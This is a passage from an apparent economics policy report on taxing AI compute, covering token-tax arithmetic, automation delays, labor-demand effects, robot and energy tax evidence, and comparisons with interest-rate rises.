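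According to Roytburg, Ramp's customers paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September. The average was 48 cents at OpenAI and 90 cents at Anthropic. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would raise the overall average by 74 percent and more than double OpenAI's. These averages are low partly because they include cached tokens. The law would have to state whether cached tokens count in full, since 50 cents could be several times the price of a million of them.

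The proposed tax has also grown relative to the price of tokens since Cuban suggested it in May. Late that month, the average price was $2.07 per million tokens, according to an index from the research firm Silicon Data, and a 50-cent tax would have added 24 percent. By late October the index had fallen below $1, and the same tax would have added more than 50 percent.

Even so, the charge would add only 1 cent to the cost of the retailer's email, because the email uses few tokens. It would add $100 to the agent's programming job, raising its cost from $350 to $450. The programmer would still cost more, at $600, but many jobs where the agent saved less money would go back to people or to a model exempt from the tax.

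A fixed charge also weakens the incentive to use smaller models. A $10 model costs ten times as much as a $1 model before the charge and seven times as much after it, whereas a percentage tax would leave the ratio at ten. The exemption for open-source models works in the opposite direction, because it would give a company that pays 68 cents for a closed model a large new incentive to switch to an open-source one. Cuban's charge could therefore move a lot of work to open-source models without much changing the total amount of automation.

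### How long a levy delays automation

When prices are falling, a business that finds AI slightly too expensive today will probably find it cheap enough later. A tax postpones that date. If the price falls at a steady rate g, then after t years it is

price = starting price × e^(−g × t)

A percentage tax multiplies this price by 1 + r, where r is the rise that customers see. To bring the taxed price down to the level at which a task becomes worth automating, the untaxed price has to fall by an extra factor of 1 + r. The time this takes is

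delay in years = ln(1 + r) ÷ g

The rate g is the yearly price decline in logarithms. If prices halve every year, g is ln 2, or 0.69. A 10 percent price rise then delays automation by 0.095 ÷ 0.69 years, or 50 days, and a rise of 0.6 percent delays it by 3 days. An electricity tax adds 0.6 percent to the rent of a chip but raises the price of tokens by less, so the delay it causes would be shorter than 3 days.

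| How fast prices fall | Delay from a 0.6% rise | Delay from a 10% rise | Delay from a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 21 days | 11 months | Nearly 4 years |
| By half each year | 3 days | 50 days | 7 months |
| At the pace of Ramp's index, February to October 2026 | 2 days | 5 weeks | 5 months |
| To a fifth each year | 1 day | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| To a tenth each year | 1 day | 2 weeks | 2 months |

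Ramp's index fell 48 percent in about eight months, a rate of roughly 63 percent a year. But it tracks what businesses pay for an average token, so it includes the effect of switching to simpler models. For a particular task, the cost of a model just good enough to do it matters more. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this cost falls by 80 to 90 percent a year. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too optimistic, because small models tend to do better on tests than in real work. A fall of 50 to 80 percent a year seems the most plausible basis for a forecast, and it means a 10 percent price rise would cause a delay of three to seven weeks.

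The formula assumes that wages and the other costs of using AI stay the same. If they do, the tax causes the same delay whether tokens are a large or a small part of the total cost. A retailer with 24,000 emails a year, just too few to justify the set-up cost, would have to wait for its token cost to fall from 20 cents to about 3 cents per email. That takes two years and seven months if prices halve yearly, and a 10 percent tax adds 50 days. In practice, some other change would probably make automation worthwhile sooner. If better models cut the time for checking each reply by 19 seconds, the retailer could automate at once, even with the tax.

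Prices also fall in jumps, when a company releases a new model or cuts its rates. A tax may therefore cause no delay for one task but delay another by several months if it leaves that task slightly too expensive after a price drop. Across many tasks, the delays average roughly the figure in the formula. The formula would understate the delay if the tax itself slowed the fall in prices, for example by discouraging companies from building data centers.

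A tax at a constant rate would delay the fall in token prices only once. If the untaxed price halved every year, a government would need a tax of 100 percent after one year and 300 percent after two to keep the price at today's level.

A fixed charge like Cuban's, by contrast, doesn't shrink as prices fall, so it causes the longest delays for tasks on which AI saves the least money per token. If prices halve yearly, a 50-cent charge would delay automation of a task worth automating at $10 per million tokens by 27 days, until the untaxed price reached $9.50. For a task worth automating at $1, the delay would be a full year, until the untaxed price reached 50 cents. A task worth automating only at 50 cents or less would never become worth automating while the charge remained, unless its other costs fell or the business used an exempt model.

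AI prices may start to fall more slowly, which would lengthen every delay in the table. Phillips notes that AI companies' costs have been rising even as their price war continues, and Landymore argues that the companies are subsidizing tokens to attract business. If the subsidies ended and prices then fell by only 10 percent a year, a 10 percent tax would postpone automation by 11 months instead of a few weeks. If prices stopped falling altogether, AI would remain too expensive for any business that the tax had priced out.

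## Would dearer AI make firms hire more people?

A compute levy would probably change total hiring very little, and could reduce it. When AI costs more, firms have a reason to give some of its work to people (the substitution effect). But firms' costs also rise, so they charge more, sell less and need fewer people (the scale effect). The closest evidence comes from tax changes that affected robots, factory equipment and energy, and it is mixed.

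### Substitution and scale

Suppose AI makes up 5 percent of the costs of companies that process insurance claims, and a levy raises its price by 3 percent. Their total costs rise by 5 percent of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent, and in a competitive market their prices rise by the same amount. If customers buy 0.8 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, sales fall by 0.12 percent, so at this point the companies need 0.12 percent fewer people.

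The substitution effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can take over from AI. If it is 1.5, a 1 percent rise in the price of AI relative to wages leads firms to use 1.5 percent less AI per worker. Most of that adjustment comes from using less AI, because a small cut in a small input leaves little work for people to take over. The gain in employment is AI's cost share times the elasticity times the percentage price rise, or 0.05 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.225 percent. Subtracting the 0.12 percent lost through lower sales leaves a net increase of 0.105 percent.

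Together, the two effects give a standard result:

percentage change in labor demand = AI's cost share × (elasticity of substitution − elasticity of product demand) × percentage rise in AI's price

The elasticity of product demand is written here as a positive number. The formula holds for small price changes in a competitive industry where doubling all inputs doubles output, and it assumes the wage stays fixed. In each row of the table, AI makes up 5 percent of costs and its price rises by 3 percent.

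| Case | Elasticity of substitution | Elasticity of product demand | Substitution effect | Scale effect | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can easily replace AI | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.225% | −0.12% | +0.105% |
| The same, with price-sensitive customers | 1.5 | 2 | +0.225% | −0.30% | −0.075% |
| People can rarely replace AI | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.03% | −0.12% | −0.09% |
| AI mainly assists workers | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.06% | −0.12% | −0.18% |

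In an industry with 100,000 employees, the first case means 105 more jobs and the second 75 fewer. The third case may be common in the short run, because AI is often so much cheaper than a person that a small tax doesn't change who does the task. In the fourth case, AI and workers are complements, so making one more expensive reduces demand for the other, and both effects reduce employment.

The second case is most likely for exporters. If foreign competitors don't pay the levy, an industry can lose many customers by raising its prices slightly. A levy is therefore more likely to add jobs at a local hospital than at a software company that sells worldwide.

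These effects are small, and they would be smaller still for most firms. The average AI budget is $2,068 per employee, which is about 2 percent of the cost of employing someone at $100,000 a year and an even smaller share of total costs. In the first case, the 0.2 percent price rise from a 1-cent electricity tax would add only 7 jobs per 100,000, even if AI made up 5 percent of costs. If many industries tried to hire at once, wages would rise, and some of the gain would go into pay instead of jobs.

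### The AI Layoff Trap

The formula takes customers' incomes as given, but people who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this lost spending and concludes that competition leads firms to automate so much that they hurt their own profits.

One of their numerical examples, converted to dollars, has seven identical firms that each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year. AI can do any of these jobs for $15,000, which saves $35,000 per job before the cost of fitting AI into the business. That cost is very small for the first job and rises steadily to $50,000 for the hundredth.

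A worker who loses a $50,000 job makes up 30 percent of the lost pay through new work or benefits, leaving them $35,000 poorer. Workers spend half their income on what the seven firms sell, so the firms together lose $17,500 in sales. The firm that automated the job loses a seventh of that, or $2,500, and its six competitors lose the other $15,000.

Each firm automates jobs until fitting AI into one more job costs $32,500, which is the $35,000 it saves minus the $2,500 it loses in sales. Each firm reaches that point at 65 jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the $17,500 in sales that they lose between them, and each would stop at 35 jobs. All seven would make more money, and 210 more people would keep their jobs.

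No firm can reach that outcome by holding back alone. If one firm automated only 35 jobs while the others automated 65, it would still lose sales because of their layoffs, and would end up $143,750 a year worse off than if nobody had automated. If it automated 65 jobs like the others, it would be $81,250 better off than if nobody had. An agreement among the firms would not last, because each could earn more by breaking it.

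| Situation | Jobs automated at each firm | Change in each firm's yearly profit | Income lost by each firm's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides alone | 65 | +$81,250 | $2.3 million |
| The firms decide together | 35 | +$306,250 | $1.2 million |
| Tax of $15,000 per automated job, refunded equally to the firms | 35 | +$306,250 | $1.2 million |
| 20% tax on profits | 65 | +$65,000 | $2.3 million |

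The $15,000 tax works because it makes each firm pay for the sales it takes away from the others:

tax per automated job = lost spending per job × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)

A firm that automates a 36th job saves $35,000, but it now pays $15,000 in tax, loses $2,500 in sales and spends more than $17,500 on integrating the AI, so it is better off keeping the employee. The refund doesn't weaken this incentive as long as a firm's share of it doesn't depend on how many jobs the firm automates.

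A tax on capital income, which in the model means profits, has no such effect. It takes 20 percent of the saving from each automated job but also cuts the firm's cost of automating it by 20 percent, so a job that was worth automating before the tax is still worth automating after it. This holds only if firms can deduct the full cost of automation right away, as US law now allows for most equipment. If the law spread those deductions over several years, a profits tax would discourage some automation.

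A universal basic income doesn't change the decision either, because firms gain the same extra sales whether or not they automate. Retraining helps by reducing the income that displaced workers lose. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would add to other firms' sales, and the right policy would be to subsidize it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that's unlikely for now, because displaced workers have usually had large, lasting losses of earnings.

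The logic is sound, but the size of the problem depends on assumptions that are hard to defend for today's economy. In the model, workers spend half their income on the products of seven firms, so those firms would have to cover a huge part of the economy. In a narrower industry, most of the lost spending would hit firms in other industries. Even a monopolist would then ignore most of the damage, which would strengthen the case for a tax. The basic model also has business owners spending none of their profits on these products. Letting them spend some narrows the gap between 65 and 35 but usually doesn't close it.

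Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is, but at least two of the simplifications could make it look larger. The model has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls. It also has no scale effect in the sense used above, because total spending on the industry's products doesn't rise when they get cheaper. Lower costs therefore never create jobs in the model, although in some of the evidence from real factories, creating jobs is their main effect.

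One way to test the model is to look at profits in industries with mass AI layoffs. Technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits, so a fall would be a sign of the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs haven't yet reached the scale needed to see this.

### How close a compute levy comes to a tax on layoffs

A compute levy raises the cost of automating each additional job, so unlike a profits tax it would affect firms' decisions in this model, but only weakly. If a levy raised the $15,000 yearly cost of AI by 10 percent, each automated job would cost $1,500 more, a tenth of the tax that solves the problem. Firms would automate 62 jobs instead of 65. Reducing that number to 35 would require a levy that doubled the cost of AI.

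No single token tax rate would be right for every task, because the amount of computing needed to replace an hour of work varies widely. In the earlier example of a retailer's complaint emails, AI saves eight minutes of an employee's time, worth $4.80, and uses 20 cents of tokens. The model's tax is 30 percent of the wage, or $1.44 per email. A token tax would need a rate of 720 percent to collect that amount. The programming agent saves seven hours of work, worth $525, and uses $200 of tokens, so the equivalent token tax rate is 79 percent.

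A single tax rate on computing power would be too low for emails or too high for programming. The tax on each task would also fall as models became more efficient, even though a person who loses a job to an efficient model loses just as much income.

The levy would also apply when nobody loses a job. A programmer who spends $200 on tokens to finish twice as much work would pay the same tax as a company that spends $200 on tokens to replace a programmer. Nothing in the model justifies taxing the programmer's use. Castro and Kim (2026), in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, make a similar objection in the South Korean debate. They would rather help firms adopt AI and help workers change jobs, without making AI more expensive to use.

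A tax on automated jobs would avoid these problems if a tax office could identify those jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing audits and mandatory reports. These might work for a bank that closes a call center, but they would work much less well for a new company that uses AI from the start and never hires the people it would otherwise have needed. The main reason to accept a tax on compute as an imprecise substitute is that compute is far easier to count.

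### When South Korea made robots dearer

South Korea came closest to testing whether a tax on automation creates jobs. From 2002, firms there could subtract part of the price of automation equipment from their corporate tax. In 2018, a new government cut this credit from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones. Small firms kept their 7 percent credit, so they can serve as a comparison group.

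In a study included in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun 2026), Braun and four co-authors found that South Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots after the cut, relative to the same industries in Japan. That response is suspiciously large, because the cut raised the price of a robot by only about 2 percent, which would imply an elasticity of about −15. Firms may have seen the cut as a sign of tougher policies to come, as Braun suggests, or something else may have reduced robot purchases at the same time.

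Braun and co-authors compared affected firms with unaffected ones of similar size, age and industry from 2014 to 2021. Affected firms cut their yearly investment by about 3 percent of total assets. Their employment rose by about 2 percent, but the margin of error is more than 3 percentage points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The result is stronger for firms that could raise money easily. Their employment rose by about 4 percent, just enough to be statistically significant. Firms with less access to money reduced investment and showed no clear change in employment. But the two groups' employment estimates differ by only about 2.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error, so the study can't show that they hired differently. Total staff costs didn't rise significantly in either group, so the additional employees may have been low-paid, or the increase in headcount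 may be partly due to chance.

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, says in summary that employment rose at affected firms. The average in the 2026 version is too uncertain to support that conclusion. Braun also cites a separate study by Kang and co-authors, which found 3.8 percent more employment at firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million). Earnings per worker fell at those firms, which again fits with hiring at the lower end of the pay scale.

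In 2018, South Korea also began lowering the maximum working week from 68 hours to 52, starting with employers of 300 or more people. This could have increased hiring regardless of the price of robots, because firms that had relied on overtime needed more staff. Comparing firms of similar size should remove most, though perhaps not all, of this effect.

The evidence suggests that making automation more expensive can save some jobs, but industrial robots are a special case. A welding robot usually does something a person would otherwise do, while an AI model may replace one employee and help another. A 2024 Bank of Korea paper, described in Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, found that firms that adopted robots employed about 2 percent fewer people. It found no evidence that AI had replaced workers, and some evidence that it had created jobs.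 AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the AI finding may already be out of date.

Even for robots, the result may not hold elsewhere. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) reports that after Japan introduced a tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment, eligible firms bought more robots. Employment at the firms that adopted them rose within one to three years. If that works in reverse, a tax on robots would reduce employment at the firms that would have bought them.

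### When the United States made equipment cheaper

The strongest evidence that more expensive equipment could reduce employment comes from American factories. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) studies bonus depreciation, the faster write-off that Senator Warner's bill would take away from AI data centers. Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2001, and it is worth most to plants that would otherwise write off their equipment slowly. The paper uses confidential census records to follow plants from 1997 to 2011, comparing the third that gained most with the rest.

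By 2011, the plants that gained most had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees than they would have had if they had followed the others. The number of production workers rose by 11.5 percent and that of other employees by 8.1 percent. If machines had mainly replaced people, employment should have fallen, or at least grown much less than capital.

Curtis and colleagues separated the scale effect from the substitution effect to explain the rise in employment. Lower costs let the plants expand, which increased their use of every input by about 10 percent. This accounts for roughly 90 percent of the increase in production workers. The rest suggests that machines and production workers are complements, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of −0.44. For other employees, the elasticity was about 0.73, so machines could replace them to some extent, but the plants' growth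 more than offset this.

Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent at the plants that gained most from the tax break, almost entirely because they hired more young and less educated workers. Productivity didn't rise. The tax break did add jobs, but there is no sign that it raised pay for people who already had jobs.

A 10 percent expansion is large for this tax break. If equipment made up a fifth of a plant's costs and the write-off made it 3 percent cheaper, total costs would fall by 0.6 percent. To produce a 10 percent expansion, sales would have to rise by almost 17 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Curtis and colleagues say the write-off may also have made it easier to finance investment, which could partly explain why the expansion was so large. A levy that slightly raised a company's monthly AI bill would be unlikely to have as strong an effect in the opposite direction.

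Some of the new jobs may also have displaced jobs at other plants. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, checked for this by looking at whole counties. Counties whose industries gained more from the write-off did add jobs, at a cost of $53,000 each. But capital kept growing after employment leveled off, which implies that firms found more ways to replace labor over time. In some estimates, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor eventually exceeded one. A levy might similarly reduce employment at first and do more to protect jobs later.

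Studies of firms that buy equipment can miss jobs at other companies. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026), in *Integrators*, note that recent research finds firms hire more people when they invest, but don't shift toward more skilled workers. They suggest that the specialists who make new machinery work are often employed by outside companies. The same is probably true of AI. If a levy led a hospital to cancel an AI project, the first people to lose work might be consultants who were not on its payroll.

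The scale effect should also apply to AI, since any cost increase makes a company's products more expensive. But the finding that workers and machines are complements may not apply. A new factory machine usually needs someone to run it, whereas a model that answers complaint emails replaces ten minutes of an employee's writing with two minutes of checking. The more work AI can do unsupervised, the less useful evidence from factories before 2011 becomes.

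### Energy levies in Britain and France

Like a compute levy, an energy tax raises the price of something that nearly every business uses but few spend much on. Britain introduced its Climate Change Levy in April 2001, at 0.43 pence per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Plants in energy-intensive industries could get an 80 percent discount if they agreed to targets for energy use or emissions. *The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared plants that paid the full rate with plants that got the discount.

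Plants that chose the discount probably differed from the others in ways that also affected employment. To account for this, Martin, de Preux and Wagner used the eligibility rules, which depended on whether pollution regulations covered a plant's activities. They estimate that paying the full rate reduced electricity use by about 23 percent. They found no statistically significant change in employment or revenue, and no sign that more plants closed.

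That is reassuring about the scale effect of a small levy, but it doesn't rule out small job losses. If energy made up 3 percent of a plant's costs, a 10 percent rise in energy prices would raise total costs by only 0.3 percent. The resulting change in employment would be too small to detect amid the hiring and firing that factories do for other reasons.

The French evidence does show job losses when energy prices rise. Marin and Vona (2021), in *The Impact of Energy Prices on Socioeconomic and Environmental Performance*, followed manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2015. Plants that negotiate cheap energy may differ from others, so Marin and Vona used national changes in fuel prices, which affected each plant according to the fuels it already used. A 10 percent rise in energy prices reduced energy use by about 6 percent and employment by about 0.8 percent. Most of the job losses were in energy-intensive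 industries that face foreign competition.

The labor-demand formula can reproduce that result if customers are sensitive enough to price. With energy at 3 percent of costs, the elasticity of product demand would have to exceed the elasticity of substitution by about 2.7. A gap that large is plausible for a steel or chemicals plant whose customers can buy abroad. Among heavy users of AI, software companies that sell worldwide are probably in a similar position.

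If AI prices affected jobs as strongly as French energy prices did, a 10 percent token tax passed on in full would reduce employment by 0.8 percent, and an electricity tax that raised the price of AI by 0.2 percent would reduce it by 0.016 percent, or 16 jobs per 100,000. Both figures probably overstate the job losses at firms where AI does work that people could do. Such a firm can sometimes hire a programmer if its AI agent becomes too expensive, whereas a factory can't replace much of its electricity by hiring people.

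## How do the channels of a compute levy differ from those of an interest-rate rise?

An interest-rate rise makes borrowing more expensive for almost everyone, so it restrains house building, car sales and hiring as well as data centers, while a compute levy raises the price of one input. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (kWh) adds as much to what a B200 AI chip has to earn as a rise of 0.44 percentage points in the return that investors require. This comparison doesn't work for ordinary buildings or for jobs.

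### How a rate rise reaches firms

An interest-rate rise reaches firms through several channels, but a compute levy has counterparts to only some of them. A central bank sets the policy rate, the interest rate on very short loans, often overnight. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), raised its policy rate in September 2026 and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October.

| Channel | Rise in the policy rate | Compute levy |
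|---|---|---|
| Borrowing costs | New loans cost more, whatever they pay for | Loans cost the same, but owning or running chips costs more |
| Collateral and bank lending | Lenders become more cautious with most borrowers | Lenders may become more cautious with data-center owners |
| Asset prices | Shares, bonds and property tend to fall | Shares in AI companies may fall |
| Exchange rate | The currency tends to rise, which hurts exporters | Little effect |
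| Household spending | Mortgages, car loans and card debt cost more | AI subscriptions cost slightly more |
| Expectations | Long-term rates can rise before the decision | Developers can change their plans before the tax begins |
| Government budget | Interest on public debt costs more | The government gains revenue |

Spending falls more after a rate rise than borrowing costs alone can explain. Bernanke and Gertler (1995), in *Inside the Black Box*, note that researchers have struggled to find a strong link between the cost of capital and spending, even though spending clearly falls after the Fed raises rates. They explain this with the external finance premium, the extra cost of raising money from outsiders instead of using a firm's own cash. Lenders charge it because they know less about a business than its owners do.

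A rate rise increases this premium as well as the basic interest rate. For example, a builder with a $2 million floating-rate loan pays $20,000 more a year when rates rise by one percentage point. The land that secures the loan may also lose value, and the builder's customers may spend less while its rent and wages stay the same. All this makes the builder a riskier borrower, so its next loan costs even more. Bernanke and Gertler estimate that higher interest payments account for slightly over 40 percent of the initial fall in corporate profits after a rate rise.

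Banks may also lend less because their own funding costs more. Bernanke and Gertler are less confident about this channel because American banks have had more ways to raise money since about 1980.

A levy can set off a similar process among data-center owners. An owner that absorbs the tax has less profit to show a lender, and its chips are weaker collateral if each one will earn less. But the levy doesn't affect the builder's loan unless the builder depends on data-center work.

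The exchange rate depends on the gap between countries' interest rates, so a rise at home doesn't always strengthen the currency. The dollar fell in the late summer of 2026 even though US bond yields rose. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September attribute the fall to narrower interest-rate gaps, better growth abroad and a joint US–Japanese intervention to support the yen.

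A rate rise eventually lowers inflation by reducing demand, whereas a compute levy raises firms' costs and can push prices up while it restrains activity. The difference is less clear in the short run, because many firms borrow to pay staff and suppliers before their customers pay them, which makes interest a production cost too. *The Cost Channel of Monetary Transmission* reports that after a rate rise, many industries go through periods in which output falls and prices rise relative to wages, as they would after a tax on an input. This pattern was much stronger before 1979.

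### Comparing the two for one chip

By a rough calculation, a small electricity tax raises a chip's rental price as much as a quarter-point rise in interest rates. At the 8 percent return and 25 percent depreciation assumed earlier, one more percentage point of required return raises the chip's user cost by about 3 percent. If ownership makes up 80 percent of the rental price, the rent has to rise by 2.4 percent. A levy that adds 0.6 percent to the rent is therefore equivalent to a quarter-point rise.

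The calculation is simpler in dollars, and it doesn't require a guess about rents:

equivalent rise in required return = levy per chip per year ÷ price of the chip

One percentage point on a $40,000 B200 is $400 a year. A 1-cent electricity tax costs $175 a year, which is equivalent to 0.44 points. The same method works for the other proposals:

| Levy | Added to what a new B200 must earn in a year | Equivalent rise in required return |
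|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kWh (Salinas) | $175 | 0.44 points |
| 1.1 cents per kWh (Virginia) | $193 | 0.48 points |
| Loss of the immediate write-off (Warner) | $430 | 1.1 points |
| 3% of receipts (one reading of Wyden's plan) | $460 | 1.2 points |
| 5.2 cents per kWh (IMF rate for climate and air pollution) | $911 | 2.3 points |

The result for the B200 is higher than a quarter of a point mainly because the chip uses a lot of electricity for its price. The result also leaves out the rest of the data center, which a rate rise makes more expensive too. In Walczak's model data center, servers account for 58 percent of the total cost, so every $40,000 of servers comes with about $29,000 of other investment. One point on the combined $69,000 is $690 a year, which makes a 1-cent tax equivalent to a quarter of a point again. Servers probably account for a larger share of an AI data center's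 cost, so the figure for a new one is likely between 0.25 and 0.44 points.

As a chip ages, an electricity tax becomes more important relative to an interest-rate rise. After a year the B200 is worth $30,000, so one percentage point of interest costs $300 a year, but the chip uses as much electricity as before. The 1-cent tax is then equivalent to a rise of 0.58 percentage points.

These figures refer to the return that investors require, which usually moves less than the policy rate. Investors in a data center care about interest rates over several years, which the Fed influences less than overnight rates. If a one-point rise in the policy rate raised the required return by half a point, matching a 1-cent tax would take a policy-rate rise of 0.88 points. The external finance premium works in the other direction for companies that depend on lenders, because it can make their borrowing costs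 rise by more than market rates.

The recent rise in bond yields could increase what a chip must earn by about as much as these taxes would. Yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September meeting, according to the Federal Reserve. If that rise fed fully into the required return, a new B200 would have to earn $140 more a year, slightly less than Salinas's tax would require. Part of the rise came from investors expecting a higher policy rate, so the Fed had affected borrowing costs before it acted.

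### Why the comparison fails for buildings and jobs

An interest-rate rise of 0.44 percentage points raises the user cost of an ordinary building by about 4 percent. A tax on data-center electricity adds nothing to the cost of an apartment block or a warehouse, so a compute levy set at any level cannot match the effect of an interest-rate change on both chips and buildings.

The user-cost formula is also an imperfect guide to what companies build. It implies that long-lived assets should respond most to interest rates, and housing investment does fall first and furthest after a rate rise. But Bernanke and Gertler found that business equipment accounted for nearly all the decline in business investment, while commercial buildings hardly responded. Their data run from 1965 to 1993, before hyperscalers existed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a 4 percent rise in user cost would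 reduce commercial construction by a similar percentage.

The comparison is even less valid for hiring, because a firm doesn't pay a purchase price for an employee. Suppose a firm pays someone $60,000 a year and borrows one month's salary, $5,000, until its customers pay. A 0.44-point rise in its loan rate adds $22 a year, or 0.04 percent of the salary. If this were the only effect, interest rates would barely affect hiring.

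Higher interest rates reduce hiring mainly because customers spend less. When fewer families can afford a mortgage, for example, builders need fewer carpenters and furniture shops need fewer salespeople. A compute levy affects hiring mostly by making AI more expensive relative to workers. A rate rise also makes chips more expensive relative to workers, but the fall in spending can easily outweigh the effect of this on hiring.

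An interest-rate rise also applies to far more investment than a compute levy. Private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year, according to the Minneapolis Fed. If the required return on all of it rose by 0.44 points, one year's investment would have to earn about $24 billion more each year. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion. A 1-cent tax and a 0.44-point rate rise may therefore affect the economy very differently, even if they have the same effect on a B200.

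### Does AI investment respond to interest rates?

AI investment has kept growing despite higher interest rates, but this doesn't prove that rates have no effect on it. Fed Governor Lisa Cook, in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, said spending on data centers and chips was soaring despite elevated rates. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed*, notes that the largest AI companies kept borrowing as rates rose.

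Economists disagree about how much the Fed can influence AI-related demand. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, calls this demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*). Fed Chair Kevin Warsh rejects the idea that investors expect returns from AI high enough to make financing costs irrelevant. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he told reporters in October (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*).

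In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh says that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September's rate rise. He also estimates that business investment grew at about a double-digit annual pace in the third quarter, but that quarter ended two weeks after the rate rise, so the estimate is almost no evidence of how companies responded.

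How a company pays for its chips affects how quickly it notices a rate rise. Morgan Stanley projects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, of which $1.5 trillion would need outside financing (Gomes 2026, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*). Companies would pay for the rest, about half, from their own cash. A company that spends its own cash doesn't face a higher loan payment, though it gives up the interest it could have earned.

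Companies can also protect themselves by borrowing at fixed rates. Google issued a 100-year bond in February 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*. A later rise in the policy rate doesn't change what Google pays on a fixed-rate bond, only what it pays on new borrowing. Similarly, a model company with a five-year lease at a fixed rent pays the same until the lease ends, while a new tenant has to cover the owner's higher financing costs. But a floating-rate loan gets more expensive almost immediately. An electricity tax applies to all of these companies, however they financed their chips.

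AI companies' borrowing costs can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to the policy rate. According to the September minutes, hyperscalers were paying much higher yields than the US government on the bonds that finance AI infrastructure. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap to the large volume of bonds and their long terms. An AI company's interest bill could therefore keep rising even if the Fed stopped raising rates.

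AI investment also pushes interest rates up, which makes it hard to measure how rates affect that investment. Market commentators cited in the minutes thought heavy borrowing for AI was competing with other borrowers and raising government bond yields. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) adds that investment booms tend to raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If companies suddenly want to build more data centers, investment and interest rates will rise together, even if higher rates are discouraging some projects.

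The response could also be too small to see. A one-point rise in the required return adds $400, or 2.7 percent, to the $14,950 that a new B200 has to earn in its first year. If customers use 1 percent less computing power for each 1 percent rise in price, the country would eventually have 2.7 percent fewer chips than it otherwise would. The Minneapolis Fed reports that the five largest investors' capital spending is on course to grow from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. A 2.7 percent difference would be very hard to see amid that growth.

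Warsh and Donovan could therefore both be right. Higher rates probably stop some data centers, especially those of developers who rely on expensive loans, but the Fed would need very large increases to slow the whole industry. A better test would compare developers with floating-rate loans to cash-rich companies after an unexpected rate change. If the borrowers canceled more projects, financing costs would be the likely reason.

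### Monetary policy and automation

A rate rise can slow automation, though central banks don't intend it to. Firms usually pay for a machine up front and for an employee month by month, so higher interest rates make the machine relatively more expensive. *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2021) models the economy with firms choosing between machines and workers. In the model, a rate rise can permanently reduce automation and output per worker, while its effects on employment and inflation fade.

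If the model is right, unemployment doesn't capture all the damage from high interest rates. It may stay low while productivity suffers if firms respond to weak demand by using fewer machines and keeping their staff. How often firms do this is uncertain. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, argues that standard models overstate how much firms replace machines with workers after a rate rise.

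Higher rates can also affect technology before any firm is ready to use it. In *Innovation, productivity, and monetary policy*, Moran and Queralto (2018) model how monetary policy changes firms' incentives to develop and adopt new technology. They estimate large productivity losses from periods when central banks wanted to cut rates further but had already reached zero. Exante Data, summarizing research by Ma and Zimmermann, reports that venture capital investment in both young and more mature startups falls after a rate rise. An electricity tax might also discourage AI startups, but it would not affect funding for a battery or biotech company.

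Gomes uses this research to argue against raising rates in response to every price increase that the AI boom causes. Gomes warns that if investment moves abroad because financing is too expensive, cutting rates several years later may not bring it back. This objection applies even more directly to a compute levy, which targets the investment that Gomes wants to protect.

The central bank could also face the opposite problem, in which AI reduces spending and the economy needs lower rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) examine this case in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Their model divides production into tasks, and AI increases the share that machines can do. Workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that people still do, so if machines go from doing 40 percent of tasks to 45 percent, workers' share falls from 60 to 55 percent.

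In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of machines save part of their income. Spending therefore falls when $5 of every $100 of income moves from workers to owners. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it automates, but this model adds a central bank, which can prevent the resulting slump by cutting interest rates.

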